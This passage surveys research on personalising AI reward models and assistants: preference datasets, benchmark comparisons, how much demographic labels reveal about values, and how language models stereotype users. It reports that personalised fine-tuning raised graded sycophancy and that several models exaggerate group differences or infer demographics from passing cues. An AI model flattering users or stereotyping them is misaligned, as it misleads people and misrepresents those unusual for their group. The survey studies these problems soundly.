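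This freedom can also create groups. Suppose four equally common kinds of user have weights of +1 or −1 on frankness and +1 or −1 on formality. Doubling the base reward for formality and halving everyone's weight on it doesn't change any predictions, but it brings users who differ on formality closer together. A clustering algorithm that looks for two groups will then split users by frankness. Rescaling frankness instead would make it split them by formality.

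Requiring weights to be non-negative and add up to one removes much of this freedom, but not all of it. Suppose users' preferences for frank over gentle replies range from −1 to +1. Two prototypes at −1 and +1 can represent every user, and so can two at −2 and +2. Both pairs give identical predictions, but the user who most prefers frank replies is 100% frank under the first and 75% frank under the second. An analyst can choose the narrowest prototypes that cover every user, but this is a convention, and a single user with a more extreme preference would change other users' percentages.

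## Which representation best predicts what real people choose?

A representation that predicts what people will choose can be useful even if its groups or axes are only conventions. Researchers test this by hiding some of each person's choices and checking how many the model gets right. Personalised models often beat a pooled model by 20 percentage points or more on simulated users, but usually by between zero and three points on real people, and sometimes the pooled model does better.

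### The main datasets

PRISM is the usual test of personalisation on real people. As *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, participants filled in a survey about themselves and wrote a few sentences on how they wanted an AI to behave. They then opened each conversation with their own prompt, rated replies from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they had rated highest. The 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations and gave 68,371 ratings, or about five conversations and 46 ratings each.

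Reward models need comparisons, and a researcher can extract few or many from those ratings. Taking only the two best replies from each opening turn gives about six comparisons per person. The split that Eldagla and colleagues used has a median of 15 test comparisons per person. Participants wrote their own prompts, so no two of them judged the same pair of replies, and researchers can't directly measure how often they would have disagreed.

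Community Alignment is larger, with 233,000 comparisons from 15,000 people in five countries. People gave about 16 comparisons each on average, but some gave far more. Eldagla and colleagues worked with 200 English-language users who had a median of 225 each. A third source, the Reddit summary data, has only a few dozen regular annotators but thousands of choices from each.

Researchers prepare these datasets in different ways, so accuracies can be safely compared only within a single paper. An accuracy of 64% in one paper and 60% in another may not reflect a difference between the methods.

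### Simulated users

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets. Two contain simulated users, who never contradict themselves. In P-SOUPS, users have opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, so they disagree on every comparison. In Personal-LLM, each of the eight "users" is an existing reward model. The third dataset contains real choices by the five most active annotators of Reddit summaries, who all agreed about half the time.

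The most accurate method on all three was a single reward model trained on everyone's choices, with a learned embedding of each user as an input. A separate model for each user came second. Where users disagreed strongly, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. On the five real annotators, nearly every method performed about equally well. A majority vote already matched each annotator's choices 81% to 87% of the time, so personalisation had little room to improve accuracy.

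A model can have good average accuracy and still serve one user badly. One of the eight users in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model failed to capture this user's preferences, the shared model with embeddings captured them only partly, and the separate model captured them.

Dong and colleagues also tested new users who supplied between 30 and 300 comparisons. Group Preference Optimization (GPO), a network trained across many users to predict someone's next choice from a few earlier ones, did almost as well as separate models trained on the full data. Another method matched each new user to the most similar existing user and used that user's model, which amounts to hard assignment to a group of one. It barely beat the pooled model, perhaps because there were so few existing users to match.

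Fitting a reward model to individuals also sometimes weakened its other skills. Dong and colleagues started with a model already trained for safety and reasoning. Its scores on those skills fell by up to 20% when they fitted it to single simulated users, but hardly changed when they fitted it to the real annotators.

### Real questions with generated replies

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real people. It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user, along with a list of what that user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. The benchmark tests whether a reward model scores the first reply higher.

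Human raters rated both kinds of reply highly for general quality. But the replies that avoided the list scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower out of 5 on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, so a model can get some answers right just by picking the better reply.

Each user has only one question, so PAL and VPL have no past choices by that user to learn from. Ma and colleagues instead trained both on other people's choices and gave them a text profile of the new user. For PAL, they added a small network that predicts the user's membership weights from the profile. The table averages accuracy over three subject areas.

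| Model | Built on Llama 3B | Built on Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model, no profile | 70.4% | 59.2% |
| GPO with profile | 66.1% | 65.3% |
| VPL with profile | 56.3% | 66.6% |
| PAL with profile | 52.7% | 55.3% |

VPL scores seven points higher than the standard model with one language model and 14 points lower with the other. The choice of language model therefore mattered more here than the representation of the user. PAL comes last in both columns, but its weights were guessed from text, so this result is for a modified version of PAL.

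Gemini 3 Flash picked the intended reply about 75% of the time with no information about the user and about 98% of the time with the user's list, so knowing what someone wants clearly helps. But the same model had written the replies to fit those lists, so 98% is not a realistic target for predicting what real people choose.

### Recorded choices of real people

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared ways of describing a person across six datasets, including political opinions, ratings of toxic language and PRISM. In the test, a language model predicted the ratings of people new to it using a sample of their past ratings, a short text profile that another model had written from those ratings, or their demographics. The researchers measured usable information, which is how much a description lowers the average prediction penalty compared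 with no description.

Past ratings predicted best on the four larger datasets. The text profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings. Demographics generally came last, except in a US political survey, where they included political affiliation and did better than the profiles. The PRISM results were too noisy to rank the three descriptions with confidence.

Sorensen and colleagues then used hard assignment, replacing the individual profiles with a few shared ones and giving each person the one that best fit their past ratings. Two shared profiles kept 60% of the usable information for the toxicity ratings and 51% for the political survey. Eight shared profiles predicted about as well as a profile for each person.

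That result could reflect a few distinct types of people, but clusters cut from a continuum would produce much the same result. If tolerance for offensive language varied evenly from low to high, two clusters would capture most of the variance between people, and eight would capture 98%. The two toxicity profiles seem to be opposite ends of one scale, with one describing high tolerance and the other a strong reaction to negativity.

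Shared profiles kept less of the information on the other two large datasets, though still at least 20%. One covers hate speech, where people may differ in what offends them, such as profanity or stereotypes, as well as in how easily they take offence. The other, ValuePrism, is a collection of moral judgments. Sorensen and colleagues treated each of its roughly 4,500 values, rights and duties as a separate rater, so the ValuePrism result is little evidence about whether people form groups.

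Two other papers compared PAL, VPL and GPO on real choices between replies. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM and the Reddit summaries. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a part of PRISM that earlier researchers had filtered for cases where personalisation seemed likely to matter. Each paper also introduced its own method.

Cai's method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), gives each user weights on two shared base rewards, as a factor model does. It also trains the starting weights so that one small update on a new user's choices helps as much as possible. Zhang's method, P-GenRM, uses a language model to write a persona and a list of scoring criteria from the user's past choices before scoring each reply. SynthesizeMe, an earlier method that appears in both papers, also writes a persona but uses the same one for every request.

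| Method | PRISM (Cai) | Reddit summaries, 150 choices each (Cai) | Filtered PRISM (Zhang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 64.4% | 68.1% | 63.3% |
| PAL | 61.5% | 66.5% | 56.7% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.6% | not tested |
| VPL | 64.3% | 67.8% | 58.3% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| SynthesizeMe | 64.4% | 68.1% | 62.8% |
| The paper's own method | 64.9% | 69.3% | 65.3% |

PAL trailed the pooled model every time. VPL and GPO roughly matched it in Cai's tests and fell five or six points behind in Zhang's. Only the papers' own methods beat it in every column where they appear, by between half a point and two points. (Cai and colleagues report slightly higher figures for MRM with a newer underlying model, but the other methods didn't have that advantage.)

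P-GenRM also tests how well similar users' preferences can replace or supplement a person's own history. They were a poor substitute for it and added little when combined with it. Zhang and colleagues grouped users around 50 prototypes and let the model borrow the preferences of a user's nearest neighbours. Averaging 16 scores based on the user's own history with eight based on neighbours gave 68.1% accuracy on PRISM. Averaging 32 scores from the user's own history gave 67.7%, a difference within the margin of error. The eight neighbour-based scores alone gave 57.7%.

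Cai and colleagues report that for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, every method did worse than guessing. Much of this could be bad luck. If a model were right 65% of the time for everyone and each person had 15 test choices, the unluckiest tenth would average only about 43% accuracy.

### Removing the personal part

A personalised model also learns what its users have in common, so it may beat an off-the-shelf reward model without learning anything about individuals. Eldagla and colleagues built Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) to separate these two effects. It splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part:

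wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ

Setting every user-specific term δᵤ to zero after training on Community Alignment changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The shared part alone beat the off-the-shelf reward model by about three points, so nearly all of the improvement came from learning this population's common tastes.

Learning a personal part for new users made predictions slightly worse. For 60 people outside the training data, the shared part alone predicted 66.6% of choices correctly. Adding a personal part lowered this to 65.4% after five comparisons and 66.1% after 50.

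A null result like this could mean that the method can't find individual preferences. To check, Eldagla and colleagues tested it on their 60 simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The reward fitted to each user predicted that user's choices 40 percentage points better than the reward fitted to another user chosen at random. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

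They also planted a preference in the real PRISM data by altering the numbers that represent each reply, so that half the users leaned one way and half the other. With 15 comparisons per person, RBD's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. RBD can therefore find strong individual preferences in a dataset of PRISM's size, at least when they take the form it is designed to detect.

### PRISM participants two years later

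Predicting people's recorded choices is still different from having them talk to an assistant. Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back after about two years, and 530 people from 52 countries returned. Each talked to four versions of Llama 3.1 side by side without knowing which was which. One was unmodified, and another had a description of the participant in its prompt. The other two were fine-tuned on PRISM, one on everybody's pooled choices and one with a learned embedding for each participant.

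| Version | Share of first replies chosen as best | Rating after the conversation, compared with unmodified (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from pooled fine-tuning. The personal embedding added 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. This gain was statistically significant, but after the full conversation participants ranked neither version first significantly more often than the other. Participants never tried a version with somebody else's embedding, so some of the 1.5 points may come from the training method rather than a better fit to the person.

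Changing tastes are unlikely to explain why the gain was so small. When participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

The prompted version's poor results are probably limited evidence about prompting in general. Much of the penalty came from its shorter replies, and Kirk and colleagues used small models with prompts they hadn't optimised. Today's strongest models may make much better use of a description.

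An automated grader also scored the fine-tuned models 0.5 points higher for sycophancy on a 10-point scale, and 0.6 points higher for behaving like a friend. Participants gave better ratings to conversations with more of either behaviour. A more accurate model of someone's choices will therefore rank flattering responses higher if that person tends to reward flattery, even if they would rather hear the truth.

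### Why personalisation adds so little on real data

People may mostly agree about the comparisons in these datasets. PRISM's models were told to keep replies under 50 words, which leaves little room for differences in style, and one reply is often better than the other. Personal prompts, such as a question about prayer, also give a pooled model some information about the user, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training can pick up such patterns. On the political survey, by contrast, people disagree about the questions, and Sorensen and colleagues found that past answers helped prediction a great deal.

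Another possibility is that each person supplies too few choices. About a dozen relevant comparisons are enough to distinguish someone who picks frank replies 88% of the time from someone who picks them half the time, but distinguishing 60% from half takes nearly 200. RBD's success with planted preferences therefore doesn't rule out many real preferences that are too mild for 15 comparisons to reveal. Too little data is a less likely explanation for the result on Community Alignment, where adding a personal part didn't improve predictions even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. However, their comparisons covered many subjects, so probably far fewer were relevant to any one preference.

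Choices are also noisy. Participants in the PRISM-X experiment rated and ranked the same four conversations, and their highest-rated model was also their top-ranked one only 69% of the time. Across all pairs of models, the two measures agreed just under 80% of the time. If the two measures' errors are independent and equally common, a perfect predictor of each person's preferences would match either measure on about 88% of pairs. Most predictive models in the tables above score between 57% and 69%, so noise alone probably doesn't explain why personalisation doesn't improve their accuracy. However, short single replies may be harder to judge consistently than whole conversations, in which case the real ceiling is below 88%.

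Finally, the models may not capture what divides people. RBD represents each reply by numbers from an existing reward model, which was trained to score general quality, and treats a person's score as a weighted sum of those numbers. If two replies differ in religious outlook and the numbers barely reflect this, extra choices won't help. Methods that work from written descriptions have done somewhat better on PRISM. P-GenRM beat the pooled model by two points, and PLUS also beat it for users in its training data. P-GenRM was also trained to reason before scoring, which may have improved its scoring of replies in general. But its performance dropped sharply when it used only neighbours' preferences, which suggests that a person's own history contains useful information.

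Mild differences and scarce data seem the most likely explanation for the PRISM result. For Community Alignment's most active users, the way RBD represents replies seems a more likely explanation. Eldagla and colleagues say their result doesn't rule out individual preferences that are weaker or take another form.

### Why simulated users make personalisation look better

Researchers usually design simulated users to disagree with each other and to be perfectly consistent. To see how much this matters, suppose people agree on 80% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 20%, and each person reports their true preference 85% of the time. A perfect pooled model would be right 78% of the time, and a perfect personalised model 85%. If the personalised model has little data and identifies a person's side correctly on only 65% of the divisive comparisons, its accuracy falls to 80%. That is two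 points above the pooled model, similar to the leads in the tests on real people.

If we remove the comparisons on which everyone agrees and assume that users make no mistakes, the perfect pooled model scores 50% and the perfect personalised one scores 100%, although neither method has changed.

Some simulations, such as the one used to test VRF, also build in the structure that the method assumes. Language models that imitate real people have other faults. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate each returning participant, using the person's survey answers. The imitations ranked the four versions of Llama in nearly the same order as the real participants did. But when GPT-4o read a participant's actual conversations, it identified that person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. When it held its own conversations, it identified the favourite 32% of the time. In those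 conversations, it ranked the model in first position best 45% of the time and the model in last position best 7% of the time.

The simulated users also repeated details from their profiles far more often than real people did, and they were much more alike in what they talked about. A user who keeps restating their preferences is easy to personalise for, so simulations are a poor guide to how much a real user would gain. They are still useful for finding bugs and for checking that a method can detect a known preference.

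### What works best with how much data

No representation wins at every amount of data. The table gives the best-supported choice for each amount, and the boundaries between rows are rough.

| Choices per person | Best-supported approach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pooled model | The shared part of RBD beat an off-the-shelf model by three points on new users |
| About 5 to 15 | Pooled model, or a written description with a model trained to use it | On PRISM, P-GenRM led by two points and MRM by half a point, while PAL, VPL and GPO did not lead |
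| Dozens to hundreds | Past ratings for contested opinions, or weights on shared base rewards for replies | Past ratings predicted best in Sorensen and colleagues' larger datasets, and MRM led by about one point on Reddit summaries |
| Thousands | A shared model with user embeddings, or a separate model per user | Both did best on simulated users, but five real annotators gained little |

Hard assignment has its best result in the third row, where eight shared profiles did as well as individual ones on two datasets about opinions and toxicity. Nobody has shown the same for choices between chatbot replies.

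The evidence on mixed membership is inconsistent. In tests by Cai and colleagues, PAL lost to the pooled model on both datasets, while LoRe, which in effect also uses mixed membership, lost on PRISM and won by half a point on Reddit summaries. On each dataset, the gap between PAL and LoRe was larger than the gap between LoRe and either VPL or GPO, neither of which restricts users to blends of prototypes. The details of a method therefore seem to matter more than whether it uses mixed membership or a continuous space. None of these papers compared all three representations on real people while keeping everything else the same.

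Rows lower in the table require more choices from each person, and users may prefer making those choices to having a system guess what they want. Participants in the PRISM-X experiment rated the acceptability of methods that use explicit ratings or stated preferences at 74 out of 100 on average. They rated methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits at 52 on average.

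## How much does a group label say about a person's values?

A new user has made no choices for a system to learn from, so designers often start from a group label such as nationality, age band or religion. Surveys suggest that most labels narrow down a person's values only a little, because people in the same group differ from one another far more than the groups' averages do. Political party is the main exception, mostly on political questions.

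### Variation between groups and within them

Variance measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Statisticians split it into two parts, weighting each group by its size:

total variance = variance of the group averages + average variance within groups

Suppose people rate the importance of tradition from 0 to 10. One country averages 5.5, another of equal size averages 4.5, and the variance within each is 4. The two averages have a variance of 0.25, so the country label accounts for 0.25/4.25, or about 6%, of the total variance. If ratings within each country follow a bell curve, a random person from the first country rates tradition higher than a random person from the second 64% of the time.

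Real countries are in this range. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three sets of surveys with about 169,000 respondents in total. One set covered students and teachers in 67 countries, and the other two used representative samples from 19 and 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value shared within countries but different between them. According to Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, country explained on average 2% to 12% of the variation between individuals in Fischer and Schwartz's data.

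Labels within a country usually account for even less. Across 76 countries, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017), in *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, found that ethnicity does predict values, but that differences within ethnic groups far outweigh differences between them. Desmet and Wacziarg (2018), in *The Cultural Divide*, applied the same approach to the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972. Their measure for a label is

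share = 1 − (chance that two people in the same group answer differently) / (chance that any two people answer differently)

If 60% of men and 50% of women support a policy, two people chosen at random will give different answers 49.5% of the time, and two people of the same sex will do so 49% of the time. Gender therefore accounts for only 1% of the variation in answers, despite the ten-point gap. In a summary for ProMarket, Desmet and Wacziarg report that the average share of variation explained is 0.6% for gender, 1.1% for race, 1.4% for party and 2.4% for education. Together, 11 labels, including religion, income and region, explained only 11% to 16% of the variation, depending on the year.

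These figures probably understate how well labels predict people's stable values. Some of the variation within groups comes from people who misread a question or would answer differently tomorrow. If half of all the variation were such noise, labels that explained 15% of the variation in answers would explain 30% of the stable variation, and the other 70% would still be within groups.

A label can also be more informative about what a value means in practice than about how important it is to someone. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered. The typical examples differed between countries, but in a second study, 677 participants could usually match examples from another country to the right value. Hanel and colleagues also cite earlier research in which Turkish people valued equality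 as much as other Europeans did but endorsed gender equality less. An assistant that knows a user's country may therefore be able to choose examples that are more familiar to the user without knowing much about the user's priorities.

### Party and other exceptions

When the questions are political, party predicts people's positions better than other group labels do. The Pew Research Center (2019) surveyed 9,895 Americans about 30 political values and compared the share of each group that took a given position. The table converts the average gaps between groups into shares of variation explained by the label, assuming for simplicity that the two groups are the same size and that opinion overall is evenly divided. The last column shows how often someone who knew only the label would guess a person's position correctly.

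| Label | Average gap | Share of variation for a gap of this size | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 39 points | 15% | 70% |
| Race (white or Black) | 17 points | 3% | 59% |
| Religious attendance | 14 points | 2% | 57% |
| Education | 10 points | 1% | 55% |
| Age (under 50 or older) | 10 points | 1% | 55% |
| Gender | 6 points | 0.4% | 53% |

On questions about race, the gap between the parties was 55 points, which corresponds to about 30% of the variation.

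Party has a much larger share here than the 1.4% in the General Social Survey, partly because that survey also covers subjects such as marriage, religion and trust. The 1.4% is also an average over 44 years, and the divide between parties grew sharply towards the end. Desmet and Wacziarg point out that people can choose a party to match their beliefs, so party is closer to a summary of someone's political opinions than to a background trait like age. This helps explain why it predicts those opinions so well.

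Other labels also predict values better on some subjects than on others. Desmet and Wacziarg found that, averaged over all 11 labels, the divides between groups were largest on free speech, sex and religious practice, and small on government spending and confidence in institutions. Views on religion and sexuality also vary more between countries than economic values do.

A group label can help rule out some sets of values even when it can't identify the right one. Pew Research Center's *The political typology illustrates gaps in political values* (2026) divides 10,357 Americans into nine clusters by their answers to 30 questions. Only 1% of Black adults are in the cluster called No Apologies Right, compared with 12% of white adults. But the most common cluster among Black adults, which is moderate and mostly Democratic, contains just 35% of them, and the most common cluster among white adults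 contains 15%, so guessing a person's cluster from their race alone would usually be wrong.

### A label compared with one direct answer

A label loses most of its usefulness once a user has answered even one relevant question. Suppose that stable differences in how much people value tradition have a variance of 1, and that country accounts for 12% of it. Knowing someone's country reduces the variance to 0.88. Suppose the system instead asks the person one question about tradition, and half the variation in answers is noise. If both the values and the noise follow bell curves, the answer reduces the variance to 0.5. Adding the country label then reduces it only to 0.47.

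Asking the user a question works only if it is about the value that matters for the request. An answer about tradition may reveal nothing about whether someone wants frank feedback, and a system can't ask about everything in advance. A label is therefore most useful at the start, or on a subject the user has never mentioned.

### What language models do with a profile

Language models could in principle use a group label as a weak clue to a person's values. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how models actually use such labels, with data on 1,000 people from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and priorities. Seven models answered 55 questions, five from each of 11 subject areas, first with no information about the user and then with a profile giving the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.

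Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between a person's 55 real answers and the model's answers, averaged over everyone. A score of 1 means the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly. They defined each group's centre as the median human answer to each question, and counted a user as pulled towards the group if the model's answers were closer to this centre than the user's own answers were. As a human baseline, they replaced the model's answers with those of another person from the same group, whose answers were closer to the centre than the user's about 50% of the time.

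| Model | Accuracy, no profile | Accuracy, profile | Users pulled, profile | Users pulled, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69% | 47% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 67% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83% | 72% |

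Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate, and those five pulled between 55% and 83% of users towards their group's centre. To check that the models were responding to the labels, Zhong and colleagues shuffled users' group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the pull. All five models pulled users significantly more strongly towards their real groups than towards the shuffled ones, for all six profile attributes.

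The accuracy gains are less impressive than they look. Some values are popular with almost everyone and the questions use different scales, so a model can get a high correlation by giving every user the same typical answers. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.599 with no information about the user, and the best score with a profile was only 0.617. Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ-32B gained the most, but their default answers were poor, so a profile may have helped them mainly by prompting more typical human answers.

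### Is the pull a mistake?

A good statistician with the same information would also produce the pull that Zhong and colleagues interpret as stereotyping. Suppose a group's answers to a question average 6, with a variance of 4. Guessing 6 for everyone gives an average squared error of 4. Guessing the answer of a random group member gives an average squared error of 8, because the guess varies as well as the person's answer. Almost everyone would count as pulled by the measure under the first method, but only about half would under the second. The human baseline of 50% is therefore the score of the less accurate method, and a model shouldn't aim for it.

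A low rate isn't necessarily good either. A model that reproduced every user's answers perfectly would score 0%, but so would one that gave only very extreme answers. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, 28%, and also the lowest accuracy of any model given a profile. The study doesn't include the most useful comparison, a simple predictor that gives everyone their group's typical answers. If a language model were no more accurate than that predictor, its predictions would be no more informative about the user than the group's typical answers.

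The distances between groups are better evidence of stereotyping. A predictor using the true centres would place groups exactly as far apart as they are. With profiles, five models placed them further apart, by 3% for Llama 3.1 70B, about 40% to 46% for Qwen2.5 7B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, and 77% for QwQ-32B. Limited information can't justify that exaggeration. GPT-5.1 placed groups about 5% closer together than they are, so its high rate of pull looks more like ordinary statistical caution.

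Even justified caution misrepresents some individuals. If a model predicts the group average of 6 for a user whose true answer is 10, the prediction is four points too low, and asking the model again won't correct it. Guessing the centre minimises the average error, but the largest errors fall on people who are unusual for their group.

### Does a conversation reveal the individual?

Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a conversation about careers or investments that mentioned the same personal details. This reduced the pull in all seven models, from an average of 66% to 44%. They conclude that dialogue preserves more of the individual than a list of labels does.

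The accuracy figures don't support that conclusion well. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 0.613 with a profile to 0.539 after a career conversation and 0.574 after an investment one, both lower than its score with no information. The same was true of DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A language model wrote the conversations from each person's demographic profile, so they contained no independent evidence of that person's values. In this experiment, moving away from the group's centre probably added noise.

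The researchers then used 80 real conversations from PRISM. Three of the four models tested gave answers further from the group's centre when they read a conversation than when they read a profile. This result is more encouraging, because real conversations contain evidence about the individual. But the researchers measured only distance from the centre and had no record of how these users would have answered the survey, so they could not tell whether the models moved towards the users' actual values.

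### Whom labels help and whom they hurt

A model that relies on a group label also needs an accurate picture of the group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this in 23 models with public weights. It used 43,402 ratings from 971 people of how intimate tweets are, how offensive Reddit comments are and how polite work emails are. Each model rated the same texts on the same five-point scale, given either no information about the rater or one or two labels, such as "woman" or "Black". The target was the group's actual spread of ratings, so a poor score can't be attributed to unusual individuals.

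The score is 1 − d/4, where d is the average number of steps that ratings would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the group's. Suppose half a group rates a comment 2 and half rates it 4, while the model gives it a 3 with certainty. Every rating would have to move one step, so the score is 0.75, even though both distributions average 3.

With no label, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated raters. The score was 0.047 higher for white raters than for Black raters in instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, and 0.089 higher in base models, which haven't had that training. Gender made almost no difference.

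Adding a group label slightly improved 10 of the 11 base models. For instruction-tuned models, the average effect was close to zero, but labels moved their ratings closer to those of white people and men and further from those of women and of Asian and Black people. The harm was greatest on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.035 for women and for Asian raters, 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. A fall of 0.074 is equivalent to moving about 30% of the ratings one step further from where they should be.

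The next table shows why. It compares how much each group's offensiveness ratings actually differ from the average rater's with how much the group's label shifted instruction-tuned models' ratings. Ratings run from 0 (not offensive) to 1 (very offensive).

| Group | Real difference from the average | Shift caused by the label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
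| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |

Women rated the offensiveness of comments almost exactly as the average person did, but the label "woman" made the models' ratings higher. For Black raters, the label shifted the models' ratings in the right direction, but about 50% too far. Asian raters gave lower politeness ratings than average, but the label raised the models' ratings.

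Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be one cause of these uneven effects, because labels helped base models with every group. That is plausible, but base models also had more room to improve. Without labels, they scored 0.077 lower than instruction-tuned models and tended to rate comments as too offensive. A label that happened to lower their ratings could help without conveying anything about the group. This happened with politeness, where the models' ratings started far too low. Labels tended to raise them, which improved the match even though only 5 of the 11 profiles shifted ratings in the direction that the group actually differed.

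The finding that unlabelled models agree more with white raters may not apply to other data. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models on four datasets. On the two that Occhipinti and colleagues also used, which contain offensiveness and politeness ratings, the models again tended to agree more with white raters, but on a separate set of toxicity ratings they agreed more with non-white raters. The estimated chance of agreement stayed between 46% and 55% for every group, and how much people disagreed about a text predicted the models' agreement far better than any demographic trait did.

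Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), who assembled the ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues used, fine-tuned models on raters' past judgments. Occhipinti and colleagues report that this showed demographic labels predict a person's judgments worse than that person's own earlier ratings do, which matches what Sorensen and colleagues found on their larger datasets. The useful information in such data is therefore mostly about individual raters, so a model fine-tuned on labelled ratings to learn about a group may still predict a new member's judgments poorly.

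### Labels that nobody gave

An assistant may act on a group label that the user never supplied, because names, dialects and topics can suggest one. *Reading between the prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) showed that soft demographic cues lead language models to adapt to users according to stereotypes, even on tasks unrelated to values.

Zhong and colleagues' conversations show how little a user may need to mention. In one, a simulated user asks how to earn more and says in passing that he is 57 and does clerical work in Serbia. Across the career conversations, the user's first message averaged 25 words and contained 71% of the demographic terms the user mentioned in the whole conversation. The researchers cut these conversations short for 200 users and measured how many of them the models pulled towards their group's centre.

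| What the model read | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 81% | 79% | 84% |
| One turn of conversation | 85% | 62% | 77% |
| Three turns | 81% | 57% | 74% |
| Five turns | 24% | 37% | 73% |

After a single question about careers, GPT-5.1's answers on unrelated subjects like religion or politics were as close to the group's centre as if the user had filled in a form. This effect largely disappeared by the fifth turn in GPT-5.1, faded gradually in DeepSeek-V3 and barely changed in Qwen2.5 72B. All three models are older than today's leading ones, and the differences between them suggest that a developer would have to test each new model separately.

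Small models can also react to the same details inconsistently. Llama 3.1 8B predicted from the Serbian clerk's profile that he had fairly little confidence in elections. After the career conversation, it chose "a great deal" and cited his residence in Serbia as a reason. After the investment conversation, it chose the same option but gave the explanation that he had no confidence at all.

Zhong and colleagues tested a possible remedy with GPT-5.1, which was to give the model facts about a user's values. To each person's demographic profile, they added statements based on that person's real survey answers, such as "this user strongly values family". The share of users pulled towards their group's centre rose from 81% to 93%. They suspect that the statements worked as further clues to the person's group. But true statements could also have removed random errors that had kept some answers away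 from the centre, and without accuracy figures for this test, we can't tell which happened.

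## Do a person's values shift with context?

Knowing that a user strongly values family helps an assistant only if family still matters to the user at the next request. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose 1992 theory most value researchers use, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, so family should matter to the user at work as much as at home. Yet people act on different values at different times. Someone may try to outdo a colleague in the morning and cook for a sick friend in the evening.

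Schwartz's theory also gives reason to expect such shifts. He arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones, such as achievement and benevolence, on opposite sides. A single act can't promote two opposing values, so someone who holds both has to act on them at different times.

### Value traits and value states

*Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2018) resolves the apparent conflict by separating two things psychologists had called by one name. A value trait is how important a value is to a person in general, and a value state is how important it is to them at a particular moment. The state depends on both the trait and the situation. A person who values benevolence highly won't be benevolent all day, but will respond more readily when somebody needs help.

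A person's general values (traits) can relate to behaviour differently from their values in the moment (states). Skimina (2020), in *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure*, gives the example of religious practice. People who generally care more about tradition pray or attend services more often, while people who generally care more about looking after those close to them do not. But during religious practice, people rate looking after those close to them as more important than they do at other times, perhaps because they are praying for their families.

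A person's values can be stable in general but hard to predict in the moment. Suppose 40% of the variance in momentary ratings of a value comes from lasting differences between people and 60% from changes within each person. A single rating is then a poor guide to someone's usual level. Averaging 37 ratings per person shrinks the within-person part to 0.6/37, so lasting differences account for 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6/37), or 96%, of the variance in the averages. This works only if the 37 moments are a fair sample of the person's life. An assistant that someone uses only at work would get a precise estimate of what they value at work, but not necessarily of what they value elsewhere.

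### A week of everyday activities

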